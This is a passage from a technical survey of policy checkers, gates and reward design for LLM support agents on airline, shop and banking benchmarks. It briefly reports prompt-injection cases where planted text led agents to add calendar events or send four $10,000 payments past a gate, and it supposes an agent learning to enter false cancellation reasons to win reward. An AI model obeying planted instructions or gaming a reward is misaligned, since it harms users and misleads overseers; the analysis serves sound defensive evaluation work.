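Replay can show that a rule refuses many calls, but someone still has to decide whether the refusals are right. Yu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the hand-written checker that they use to measure violations. They took 160 state-changing calls from airline and shop conversations; the checker had failed 60 of them and passed 100. The model read each conversation up to the call, along with the clauses that the checker encodes, and judged the call without seeing the checker's verdict.

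The model returned a verdict on 159 calls and agreed with the checker on 82 of them, or 51.6%. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.02. Giving the model the whole policy didn't help, with 50.0% agreement and a κ of −0.01.

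These figures don't show whether the checker or the model was wrong. For the 77 disagreements, the researchers worked out the disputed facts again from the recorded tool results.

| Cause of the disagreement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model got a recorded fact wrong | 30 | It treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour window |
| The model and the checker read a clause differently | 43 | 24 concerned whether one "yes" covers several changes, and 19 whether the agent had to list the details first |
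| The checker missed a violation | 3 | A refund went to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and two exchanges swapped an item for itself |
| Unresolved | 1 | |

Yu and colleagues added rules for the two clauses involved in the three misses and measured the shop conversations again. The violation rate without a gate rose from 27.7% to 30.8%. With the gate, it roughly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for either clause.

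A near-chance agreement score would have been a poor reason to discard the checker, since most of the disagreements were differences in interpretation or mistakes by the model. But the researchers resolved only the disagreements, so they would have missed any case among the other 82 calls where the checker and the model made the same mistake.

### An error that both rule sets shared

Comparing two checkers has the same weakness, which is worse when they have a common origin. Yu and colleagues ran their compiled and hand-written airline rules on the same conversations. The hand-written rules rejected all 228 calls that the compiled rules rejected.

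Despite this perfect agreement, both sets wrongly refused cabin changes. They used the same predicate for basic economy, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The hand-written rules also counted those changes as violations, which raised the airline violation rate from 63.5% to 66.3%.

The model judge exposed the error when it checked 109 refusals from solved conversations against the full policy. It considered 57 of the refused calls permitted, and 48 of those were again about consent. Of the other nine, the transcripts supported the rules in six, and three were cabin upgrades that the rules should have allowed. The judge also made many mistakes, and in a fourth case it misread the basic-economy clause the same way the rules did. It could still find the error because it worked from the policy rather than the shared predicates.

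A second checker is therefore most useful when its author works from the policy alone and writes new predicates. In this case, testing one known-good call would have been enough and taken much less work. That call, a basic-economy customer changing cabin on the same flights, would have failed under both sets of rules.

### Faulty reference answers

A benchmark's reference answers also contain errors, so they can't settle these disputes on their own. Princeton HAL kept 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Besides forbidden cancellations, the faults in the rest include answer keys that contain wrong passenger details or values of the wrong type, or that issue a certificate when the required conditions aren't met. Some tasks are too vague to have one correct answer, and others request actions that are impossible because the dates have passed.

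These errors can make a checker's correct rejection look wrong, for example when the reference answer includes a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues used reference answers to count wrong rejections, so their count may include such cases. A developer who adjusted the checker until it matched every reference answer would copy the benchmark's mistakes into it.

The programs that score benchmarks can also be faulty. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 after finding defects in the original material. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of these, the scoring program counted skipped tests as passed, and in another it gave different verdicts when run repeatedly on the same solution. Five more of the 45 had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on which arguments an agent may leave out.

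The researchers found many of these defects by labelling each test case before running any verifier, then comparing the labels with the verdicts. When a label and a verdict differed, they checked the task's requirements instead of assuming that either was right. The same procedure suits a policy checker. If it rejects a call in a reference answer, a person should look up the clause and the database record, then correct the checker or drop the task.

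## Measuring how much of the policy the checker covers

Tests show whether a check gives the right verdict, but they can't reveal a clause that has no check at all. A checker with three perfect rules would pass every test of those rules even if the rest of the policy had no checks. A company needs to know how much of the policy the checker covers before it trusts a low violation rate.

### Three measures on one example

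Coverage can mean at least three things:

- **Clause coverage** is the share of the policy's clauses for which the checker has a rule.
- **Binding coverage** is the share of the necessary bindings that exist. A clause that governs seven tools needs seven bindings, one for each tool.
- **Violation coverage** is the share of the agent's actual violations that the checker detects.

Suppose a shop's policy has only four clauses, and reviewers have found 50 violations in a month of conversations. The checker has rules for two of the clauses, and its consent rule is missing from one tool, the one that changes the address in a customer's profile. (All the numbers are invented.)

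| Clause | Tools it governs | Tools bound | Violations | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer says "yes" before a change | 7 | 6 | 44 | 42 |
| An order is delivered before a return or exchange | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| An item is not exchanged for itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 50 | 45 |

Clause coverage is 2 of 4 (50%), binding coverage is 8 of 11 (73%), and violation coverage is 45 of 50 (90%). The figures differ because clause coverage counts every clause once, binding coverage gives more weight to clauses that govern many tools, and violation coverage gives more weight to clauses that the agent often breaks.

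Now suppose the shop switches to an agent that asks for consent before every change to an order but is careless about refunds. Over the next month, it makes two profile changes without consent, accepts one return too early and sends seven refunds to the wrong card. The checker catches only the early return, so violation coverage drops to 10%, even though the policy and the checker haven't changed. Training an agent against a checker is likely to cause similar shifts, because training changes which rules the agent breaks.

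*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares a compiled set of airline rules with a reference set. The compiled set has high violation coverage but lacks the clause that bars customers from paying for a flight change with a travel certificate. The two sets still behaved identically on the transcripts that come with the benchmark. The missing clause would matter only if an agent accepted certificates for flight changes.

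### Bindings that exist but check too little

A binding can be present and still test less than its clause requires. Yu and colleagues wrote an office-assistant policy for AgentDojo that lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user asked for that title and those participants. The predicate their compiler put on the calendar tool tests only whether the user asked for some change. In one test, the user had asked for an email, but planted text contained an instruction to add an event, and the predicate allowed it. A count of clauses or bindings would still include this clause as covered.

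Other bindings do nothing. In one compiled set for AgentDojo's workspace tasks, five of the six bindings read an argument that their tools don't have. Yu and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with this set as the gate and 7.3% with no gate. A binding should therefore count towards coverage only after a known bad call has triggered it.

Binding coverage also leaves out rules about what the agent does between tool calls. Kang and colleagues classify 98.0% of the telephone-support requirements as procedural. They also prove that even an ideal run-time check can enforce a procedure only if it runs at every point where the agent could first depart from that procedure. A full set of bindings on the tools that change data therefore can't guarantee that the agent follows the diagnostic steps.

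### What the NOMOS gate let through

Yu and colleagues publish enough detail about their compiler, NOMOS, to compare these measures on a real checker. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. These counts can overstate coverage, because a section with ten clauses counts even if only one of them yields a candidate, and the compiler may later reject that candidate.

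Violations were measured with separate hand-written rules for 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses. The hand-written and compiled rules were both replayed over conversations from an agent without a gate. The ten compiled airline rules refused 228 of the 234 calls that the hand-written rules refused, or 97.4%. The five compiled shop rules refused 153 of 190, or 80.5%.

A few rules could catch so much because the agent kept breaking the same clauses. When the gate ran live on the airline desk, the consent rule accounted for 61% of its 226 refusals and the cancellation rule for another 23%. At the shop, the consent rule accounted for 84% of 208 refusals.

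Which rules are broken most often varies between agents. Palumbo and colleagues ran stronger models at the same shop, and their gate refused 153 calls. Only 27 of those lacked confirmation, while 29 involved products whose availability the agent hadn't checked and 18 came before the agent had identified the customer. Part of the difference may be because their consent rule is more lenient than that of Yu and colleagues.

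With the NOMOS gate running, 40 of the 582 state-changing calls at the shop still violated one of the 11 clauses.

| Clause | Violations let through | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of a refund, or exchange of an item for itself | 21 | The gate has no rule for either clause |
| Consent before a change | 14 | The rule is not bound to `modify_user_address` |
| Looking up an order before changing it | 5 | The gate has no rule for this clause |

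The missing consent binding explains 13 of the 14 violations. The shop has seven tools that change data, and the consent rule guards all of them except `modify_user_address`, which accounts for nine of the violations. In four more, the agent changed the address in the customer's profile and then used the same "yes" to change the address on an order. The hand-written rules treat that "yes" as used up by the first change. The gate never checked the first change, so it still had an unused "yes" on record and allowed the second. The remaining violation was a call that the rules refuse on replay but the live gate allowed.

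On the airline desk, all three remaining violations broke a clause about baggage charges. Yu and colleagues also tested a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, with the same ten rules. Without the gate, 359 of its 413 state-changing calls (86.9%) violated an encoded clause. With the gate, 2 of 28 did (7.1%), and both were changes to a reservation that the agent hadn't looked up. The rate is very uncertain with only 28 calls, but the second model did expose a gap in the rules other than the one on baggage charges.

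### Gaps in the yardstick

Measuring violation coverage requires counting all violations, but a reference checker can count only those it has rules for. When Yu and colleagues added to the checker the two shop clauses their audit had exposed, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the conversations and the gate were unchanged.

Adding the clauses raised the count of violating calls from 169 to 188 without the gate and from 19 to 40 with it. The additional calls make up about a tenth of the total without the gate and more than half with it. Their share is larger with the gate because the gate had already removed most violations of the clauses it covered. A reference checker with the same gaps as the gate would have missed these additional calls.

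The 16 and 11 clauses also leave out part of the policy. When the language model in that audit read the full documents, it flagged 14 calls that the hand-written rules had passed and that none of their clauses covered. The flagged problems included a changed origin or destination, a price the agent hadn't recalculated and a cancellation for a reason insurance doesn't cover. The model also made many factual mistakes, so someone would need to verify the 14 before calling them violations.

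Formally proved checkers have this problem too. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate with a decision procedure proved correct in Lean, and on τ²-bench the gate executed no call that its formal policy forbids. That policy contains only the rules enforceable on tool calls. A language model helped draft it and people corrected the draft, but the proofs can't detect a rule missing from it. Both the claim of zero violations and the claim of 6.9% therefore need a list of the clauses they cover.

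### The Cedar policies

Mondl and colleagues say their Cedar policies on medical records cover substantially more of the 88 written rules than the 23 (26%) that Hong and colleagues coded by hand. Their evidence is the share of recorded runs that the policies block.

The clearest comparison comes from 49 runs in which hostile prompts were used to try to manipulate an agent that already had the 23 hand-coded rules in place. Judged by those rules, no violations remained. Mondl and colleagues point out that this result was guaranteed, because the rules had already stopped everything they could detect. The Cedar policies blocked 42 of the 49 runs, and the other seven contained no attempt to write to a record.

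But wrong rejections also raise a block rate, so the list of rules that fired is more informative. Of the 29 Cedar rules that blocked something, 15 came from the policy document and 14 came from constraints that a language model had copied from Hong and colleagues' tool software. Two rules from the document fired most often, 416 times each. They require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. If the agents in this benchmark rarely do either, these two rules could explain why the policies blocked nearly every run that contained a write.

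The Cedar policies also miss some of what the hand-coded rules detect. In 300 ordinary runs where the agent sent plain web requests, the 23 hand-coded rules marked 39.0% as unsafe, while the Cedar policies blocked 30.3%, so at least 26 runs broke a hand-coded rule without triggering a Cedar policy. Only 89 of the 300 runs included a write, and the Cedar policies blocked little besides writes. Marking each of the 88 rules as encoded, partly encoded or missing would have measured coverage directly.

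### Passing conversations that broke the policy

The usual benchmark score is an even weaker guide to compliance. At the shop, 239 of 456 conversations without a gate passed the benchmark's tests. In 52 of the 239 (22%), Yu and colleagues found at least one call that violated an encoded clause. They found the same in 17 of 98 passing conversations on the airline desk.

In most of the 52 violating conversations, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" may cover a batch of changes, about 24 violating conversations remain, still a tenth of the conversations that passed. Checking the database can't detect these violations, because its contents are the same whether or not the customer agreed to the change.

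A faulty reference answer can require the agent to violate the policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists examples from the original τ-bench airline tasks: five cancellations without a valid ground and two certificates for customers whose reservation the agent had neither changed nor cancelled.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then uses language models to score each transcript against those rules from 0 to 100. They ran it on 424 τ²-bench transcripts from three models and report that it found violations the benchmark's scoring had missed.

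In one airline transcript, a customer has seven reservations and suspects that she booked some by mistake. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finds the clashes, cancels the right two and gets the benchmark's full score of 1.0. AgentPex gives it 85. The judges found four subjective or overly polite remarks, such as that the itinerary now makes more sense, and four messages that combined text with a tool call, which the instructions forbid. The agent also never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

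These faults are small, and the last may not be a policy violation, since AgentPex took that step from a plan that a model had predicted for the task. In Sharma and colleagues' condensed transcript, Sophia asks for both cancellations in one message and the agent makes both immediately. If each change needs its own "yes", the second cancellation lacked consent, but AgentPex didn't report it. The number of violations in a perfect-score transcript therefore depends on how the auditor reads the rules as well as on what the agent does.

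In other conversations, the agent skips a check that the policy requires but reaches the right outcome by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases near-misses. For example, if an agent cancels a reservation without looking it up, the outcome is still right if the customer happened to book that morning. Skipped lookups are probably riskier for the airline agent than for the shop agent, because the airline's cancellation tool doesn't check the rules.

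### Facts missing from the record

Encoding more clauses doesn't help if the checker can't see the facts they depend on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies this problem with an assistant that shares office files. In one task, a user asks it to send the onboarding folder to a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that only HR and management may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool outputs indicate the restriction, so the assistant sends all three files.

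They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 tasks of this kind and 60 similar but harmless tasks. Each model violated the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky tasks and mishandled two to eight of the harmless ones.

Wu and Gong then built a gate with access to the missing facts, such as which contacts have left the company and who may read each document. When the agent proposes an action, the gate applies it to a copy of these records and checks whether the result meets seven conditions, one of which is that no document reaches a person who isn't allowed to see it. The gate's decisions matched human labels 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only content. This is what was possible in a favourable setting, since Wu and Gong wrote both the tasks and the records. In a real company, the same facts may be spread over several systems.

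A service desk could have the same gap. Suppose an airline forbids refunds to accounts under fraud review, and the fraud team keeps the list of those accounts in its own system. A programmer can write the rule and bind it to the right tools, which raises clause coverage and binding coverage. But the predicate can't be evaluated until someone connects the checker to the fraud team's list. The agent needs a way to look up the list too. If only the checker had access, training would penalise refunds that looked legitimate to the agent, and the agent might learn to refuse refunds more often in general.

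### Steps that pass and totals that don't

Checking more clauses also doesn't help if each rule examines one call but the policy limits several calls together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit.

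In general, if each call may spend at most m and the total may not exceed M, a check on single calls protects the total only for n calls such that

n × m ≤ M

If the policy limits each purchase to $100 and the total to $250, two purchases that each meet the $100 limit can't exceed the total limit, but three can. Making the single-call check more accurate doesn't change this, because it doesn't examine the total.

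Split refunds work the same way. Suppose a shop's agent needs a supervisor's approval to refund more than $100 on an order, and a customer wants $240 back. If the checker checks only the size of each refund, the agent can pay three refunds of $80 without approval. A running total, like the one for flight compensation, catches this within one conversation. But if the customer contacts the shop on three different days, each conversation contains only one $80 refund, so the shop has to store the total with the order. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts can split the total again when the limit is per customer.

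A correct check can also run too early. In one insurance example, a manager must review any application with more than $250,000 in past losses. The check runs when the recorded losses are $210,000, so it doesn't require a review. A later document raises the losses to $285,000, but the check doesn't run again, and the insurer issues a quote without the review. The same check needs to run again on the final figure, whereas the daily spending limit needs a new check because nothing was tracking total spending.

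Kurady and colleagues argue from constructed cases and don't measure how often such violations happen. One banking test by Yu and colleagues shows how a gate can allow forbidden payments made in instalments. The user had only asked a question, but planted text told the Llama agent to send money in several payments. The agent sent four payments of $10,000 to payees already in the account's history. The policy set no limit on the total, but it did forbid payments that the user hadn't requested. The gate allowed all four because the predicate for that clause treated any payment to a known payee as requested.

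## Handling the rules that code cannot check

Code cannot check some clauses even when it can see every record the company keeps. The airline's agent must ask about travel insurance, may cancel some insured bookings only for a covered reason, and must not give subjective recommendations. In each case, the evidence is in what somebody said. The company can change its tools to record the missing fact, replace the clause with a rough rule that code can apply, drop the training tasks that depend on the clause, leave it unrewarded, or have a language model judge it.

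### Recording the missing fact

The airline's cancellation tool takes only a reservation number, unlike the shop's, which also takes the customer's reason, so a checker has to look for the reason in the conversation. Adding a required field to the airline's tool, with the choices "health", "weather" and "other", would let ordinary code check the insurance clause.

The agent fills in the field, so it can enter "health" for a customer who wants to cancel because of a friend's wedding. She would get her refund, and training would reward the agent for the false entry. The field would then measure only whether the agent had learned which word to enter.

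The record is more reliable if it comes from the customer. The company could show her the details of a change with a button to approve them, and store her answer with the exact arguments of the tool call. Code could then check the whole consent clause, including the duty to list the details. On the telephone, the tool could require the agent to quote the customer. Code can confirm that she said those words, and a model only has to judge whether they describe a reason the policy covers. If they do, the agent has followed the policy even if she is lying.

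Some rules about what the agent says can be handled in the same way. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a support agent for a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. One of the agent's tools searches for a missing application and returns a finished reply, which the agent has to quote word for word. A text comparison would show whether it did.

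Stoianov and colleagues compared 8,680 factual claims by human operators with the sources available to the agent. About 2,190 claims lacked full support, and roughly half of those concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Building new tools took about a week, which is worthwhile for a clause that decides refunds, but adding a data field would not help with subjective recommendations.

### A stricter or looser rule

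If nobody can change the tools, a programmer can replace the clause with a similar condition that is easy to compute. A condition stricter than the clause causes false rejects, and a looser one causes false accepts.

A strict condition can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, the repaired rules that Yu and colleagues used let the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. The agent completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks under these rules, compared with 90.5% without a gate, because users often ask it to act on something it has to look up first, such as an article that a colleague has posted. On the banking tasks, where users mostly pay people they name or have paid before, success fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

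A rough rule can also be both too strict and too loose. To decide whether the user had requested a change, the same gate looked for verbs such as "update" or "pay". It blocked a request to "add an event" because "add" was not on the list. In another test, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate blocked that deletion but then allowed the agent to delete file 1, because the user's request contained a numbered list and the "1" counted as naming the file.

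A strict condition can make sense in a gate on large refunds, because a person can help the customers it wrongly turns away. In training, the same condition would teach the agent to turn those customers away. A safer condition for training is one that every compliant call meets. For example, code can require that the customer sent a message between the agent's proposal and the change. This doesn't prove that the customer agreed, but it never penalises an agent that obtained consent.

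### Leaving the clause out of training

If the company has no reliable check for the insurance clause and leaves it out of the reward, tasks in which an insured customer wants to cancel will push the agent towards breaking the clause, just as a missing 24-hour rule would.

Dropping those tasks removes the pressure but leaves the agent without practice on them. Habits from other cancellations may carry over, so a person or a gate should handle such requests once the agent is in service. Dropping tasks works for a clause that matters in a few of them, but not for consent, which comes up in almost every task that changes the database. Dropping all of those would leave little to train on.

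If the agent gains nothing by breaking a clause, it is reasonable to keep the tasks and leave the clause out of the reward. The ban on subjective recommendations is probably such a clause, although the agent might sometimes gain by using a recommendation to hurry a customer into a decision. The clause should stay in the agent's instructions, and people should read a sample of conversations to see whether violations increase.

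Leaving material out of the reward can make an agent less helpful, even when that material is unreliable. Stoianov and colleagues rewarded an agent for including the facts in a human operator's reply, and compared counting all of those facts with counting only the ones that the agent's own sources supported. Counting only the supported facts reduced the share of answers that a judge flagged as unsupported, distorted or against the rules from 39.1% to 32.5%, but it also reduced the share that addressed the customer's need from 72.6% to 68.3%.

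### Dividing the work between code and a model

The gate in *Think Before You Act*, called JevAct, uses a model only for what code can't compute. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, prepares the checks in advance:

1. It writes yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes data. One question for `cancel_reservation` is whether the customer asked to cancel or only inquired about it.
2. It combines the questions into an allow rule, a logical expression that is true when the call may go ahead.
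3. It writes a Python function for each tool. The function returns any violations that earlier tool results prove.
4. It reviews calls that these functions flagged in recorded conversations and corrects the code. On airline tasks kept out of this step, the corrections cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls.

A filter then removes the questions that fire too often. In shortened form, the allow rule for cancellations is:

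```
reservation_retrieved and no_flown_segments
and at_least_one_cancel_condition_met
and user_requested_cancellation
and user_confirmed_cancellation
```

The third condition is a single question that covers all four grounds for cancelling, so any one of them is enough.

Suppose an insured customer wants to cancel her $640 booking because of a friend's wedding. The code rules out the three grounds other than insurance, but the records can't show whether her insurance covers this reason. A second model, Kev-27B, then reads the policy, the conversation, the tool results and the proposed call. It returns only a probability for each answer, with no generated text. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 0.05. At 0.03 for the question on grounds, the gate sends the call back with that question as feedback, while at 0.20 the call runs.

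The agent may revise a rejected call twice, and whatever it proposes after that runs without another check. A question that the filter dropped counts as "yes", and a crash in the code counts as no violation. All these defaults favour letting the call through. On 260 labelled airline calls from development runs, Kev's answers caught 32 of 101 bad calls and wrongly flagged 2 of 159 good ones. Of the bad calls, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because they went against the customer's wishes, not the policy. Kev missed at least 27 of the other 59. These settings may suit a gate that should rarely interrupt, but a reward that used them would give full marks to many violations.

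An airline test with GPT-4.1 as the agent separated the contributions of the parts:

| Gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Questions and code | 72.0% |

Code accounts for most of the gain. Each version ran only once on 50 tasks, so the four-point difference between the last two rows is just two tasks. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending back every change unchecked helped as much as the full gate did, so the verdicts added no measurable benefit there.

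On the airline desk, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two. In telephone support, where JevAct also checks for skipped troubleshooting steps, it rose for all eight agents tested, including from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the telephone-support gain disappeared in a test where gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1.

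### A model that reads the whole conversation

PolicyGuard, the verifier that Kang and colleagues built, relies entirely on a model for its verdicts. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, the verifier reads the policy, a checklist for that tool and the full conversation, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it gives the agent advice specific to the conversation, such as which confirmation is missing and what to ask next.

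Kang and colleagues later compared PolicyGuard with no safeguard, using GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. On the airline desk, PolicyGuard raised pass^1 from 0.640 to 0.710, and the agent correctly handled every task that called for a refusal in all four runs. Success on tasks that required a change barely changed, from 0.433 to 0.442. ToolGuard's code checks lowered overall success to 0.575. This is the best evidence for using a model to check the rules, since PolicyGuard stopped forbidden changes without lowering success on permitted ones. However, PolicyGuard's own developers ran the comparison, and ToolGuard is only one way to write code checks.

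PolicyGuard did not change average success at the shop. In telephone support, where much of the policy concerns steps between state-changing calls, it raised pass^1 only from 0.384 to 0.406. The same researchers' next system, PolicyGuide, turns the policy into a graph of steps, and its verifier finds the agent's place in the graph each time the customer replies. This raised pass^1 in telephone support to 0.866. PolicyGuide mostly advises rather than enforces, because it intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. If the agent ignored the advice and repeated the call, the call would go through.

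### Code and a model verifier side by side

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and ran it on the airline desk against their compiled gate.

| | Compiled gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Verifier calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |

Neither difference in success is statistically significant, though a test with only 50 tasks could have missed a real difference. The verifier added 74% to the running time. When the researchers replaced it with a model on their own hardware, pass^5 dropped to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's score and below even the 20.0% measured with no gate. The developers of the gate and of PolicyGuard each tested their own system.

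Kang and colleagues defend model judges, arguing that much of the policy concerns dialogue, which code can search for keywords but can't understand. Yu and colleagues reply that judges get plain facts wrong, as theirs did in the audit of 160 calls, and that verdicts change from one judge to another. Other results support both complaints. When Stoianov and colleagues gave the same trained agent's answers to four judges, the judges flagged between 1.5% and 9.5% of them. All four ranked that agent above its main rival, so comparisons between agents may depend less on the choice of judge than absolute rates do.

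A judge can also make correct work wrong. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had one model review another's tool calls before they ran. With o3-mini as the reviewer, feedback corrected 36.8% of the wrong responses and spoiled 11.7% of the right ones. If an agent is right nine times in ten, a reviewer with those rates would correct about four responses in every 100 and spoil about eleven. The paper's accuracy scores still rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the two rates. The models are old, but both rates are still worth measuring when adding a reviewer.

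Price is a weaker objection to using a model as a judge than it was. *Think Before You Act* estimates that Kev-27B costs $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answers the questions. But very small judges can fail on long conversations. In the longest inputs, a 9-billion-parameter version of Kev caught 2 of 32 bad calls, while the 27-billion-parameter version caught 11.

These comparisons suggest that a model should not decide anything that code can read from the database. A model can judge rules that depend on what was said in the conversation, preferably by answering one narrow question at a time. However, none of the comparisons tested a model judge used during training.

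### A rulebook judge inside the reward

The referral-programme study by Stoianov and colleagues included a judge's verdicts on policy in a reward. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 4,270 past support conversations, with eight attempts at each. In an early version of the reward, a judge compared the attempts on precision (how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its factual claims) and coverage (how fully the answer includes the supported facts from the human operator's reply). The base score combined the two and added a small bonus for looking up the right documents.

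An answer can do well on both and still break a rule. The tools show the agent how much the inviter will earn, for example, but the agent may not tell the invited friend. The researchers therefore added a second judgement. The judge receives a rulebook taken from the agent's own instructions, along with the conversation, the customer's records and what each attempt retrieved. It gives each attempt a compliance score g between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

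reward = base score × (0.4 + 0.6g)

With a base score of 0.8, an answer earns 0.80 if g is 1, 0.56 if g is 0.5 and 0.32 if g is 0. If no attempt breaks a rule, all receive full compliance credit, so a refusal has no advantage over a helpful answer.

An answer with the worst violation thus keeps 40% of its base score. Even when every attempt breaks a rule, their scores can still differ, so the agent can learn from them. But an answer that breaks a rule can also score higher than one that complies. An otherwise perfect answer that discloses the inviter's bonus would earn at least 0.40, more than a compliant answer with a base score of 0.35.

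The researchers then changed the reward in stages. "Flagged" is the share of text answers with an unsupported claim, a distortion or a broken rule.

| Reward | Flagged | Addressed the customer's need | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rulebook penalty | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Rulebook penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Rulebook penalty, more weight on precision | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
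| Specific checks in place of the overall compliance score | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| The same, with penalties for long or malformed output | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The researchers wrote 14 specific yes-or-no checks based on recurring complaints from support-quality assessors, who had reviewed 674 answers. They kept the ten that the agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human operators did. Each check has a weight from 0.1 to 0.5, with the highest weights for mandatory rules and forbidden disclosures. The severity v is the sum of the failed checks' weights, capped at 1. In the formula, 1 − v replaces g, so the 40% floor remains. This version also penalised answers that missed the customer's need, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the narrower questions.

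The final agent had fewer flagged answers than the same model trained to imitate conversations by GPT-5.5 (8.6% against 13.6%), and about half as many answers flagged for breaking a rule (6.3% against 12.2%). But it addressed the customer's need less often, in 71.5% of cases, compared with 80.4% for the imitation-trained model and 89.0% for the untrained model. The untrained model was hardly usable, however, because 68.6% of its answers were flagged.

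GPT-5.5 supplied the verdicts in training and also judged the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to that model's grading. The evaluation judge's agreement with human reviewers was mixed. On 1,025 answers, it flagged 74% of those in which at least one reviewer had marked an error, and 83% of its flags matched such a mark. The researchers reviewed all 291 disagreements and found that the judge had missed 103 real errors, while the reviewers had missed 40 omissions that it caught. Another 70 disagreements arose because the reviewers' software had corrupted the currency symbols.

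Live results depend less on the judge. In a randomised test against the bank's old scripted bot, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and human reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of a sample of the new agent's conversations. The test covered the whole system, including new documents and tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. An earlier trial gives reason for caution about judged rewards in general. One version of the agent had learned to follow the structure and tone of model operator answers, and a judge calibrated on human preferences favoured it in 74.2% of decided comparisons. But with real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

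This agent's tools are all read-only, so it can't cancel a booking or issue a refund. The study therefore shows only how a judged penalty affects what an agent says. Nobody has yet shown how such a penalty works for a policy on state-changing calls.

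## Turning the checker's verdicts into a reward

A checker gives a verdict on each call, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt or for each step within it. The formula that produces this number determines how much a violation lowers the reward compared with a failed task.

### One group of eight attempts

In group-based training, *MUA-RL* and several other studies compute the advantage of attempt i from its reward r_i as

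A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely.

Suppose an airline customer wants a cabin upgrade and an extra bag, and the agent makes eight attempts. In four, it gets her consent and makes both changes. In two, it makes the same changes without asking. In the last two, it adds the wrong number of bags and fails the task.

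If the checker has no consent rule, the six attempts with the right final database receive a reward of 1, and the two failures receive 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. Training then encourages the successful attempts that skipped consent as much as those that asked for it.

If the checker catches the two violations and reduces their rewards to 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The four clean attempts then get +1, and the two violating attempts get −1, the same as the failed attempts.

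A false reject occurs if the checker requires a "yes" for each change when the airline accepts one for both. In two of the clean attempts the agent asked once, and in the other two it asked twice. Only the attempts with two questions then keep their reward, and their advantage rises to +1.73. The attempts with one question get −0.58, the same as those with no consent at all, so the agent learns to ask twice.

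The agent learns nothing from a group if the checker wrongly rejects every attempt in it. For example, if the customer says "go ahead" and the checker accepts only "yes", all eight attempts score 0, so every advantage is zero.

### The price of a violation

Let u be 1 if an attempt completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the number of violations. The strictest formula gives no reward after any violation:

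r = u if v = 0, and r = 0 otherwise

This favours attempts that are both successful and clean. It treats an honest failure, a success with one violation and a failure with five violations alike, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses nothing by breaking another. (The rulebook penalty in the bank's referral programme is a softer version, because it leaves part of the reward in place.)

The formula also makes rewards rarer. *MUA-RL* uses an all-or-nothing reward for task success. It removed the test of whether the agent had told the customer certain facts, after finding that the test made it harder for the agent to learn correct tool calls. Adding a dozen policy clauses to such a reward could cause the same problem, especially for an agent that rarely completes a task without errors.

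A penalty per violation distinguishes these cases:

r = u − λv

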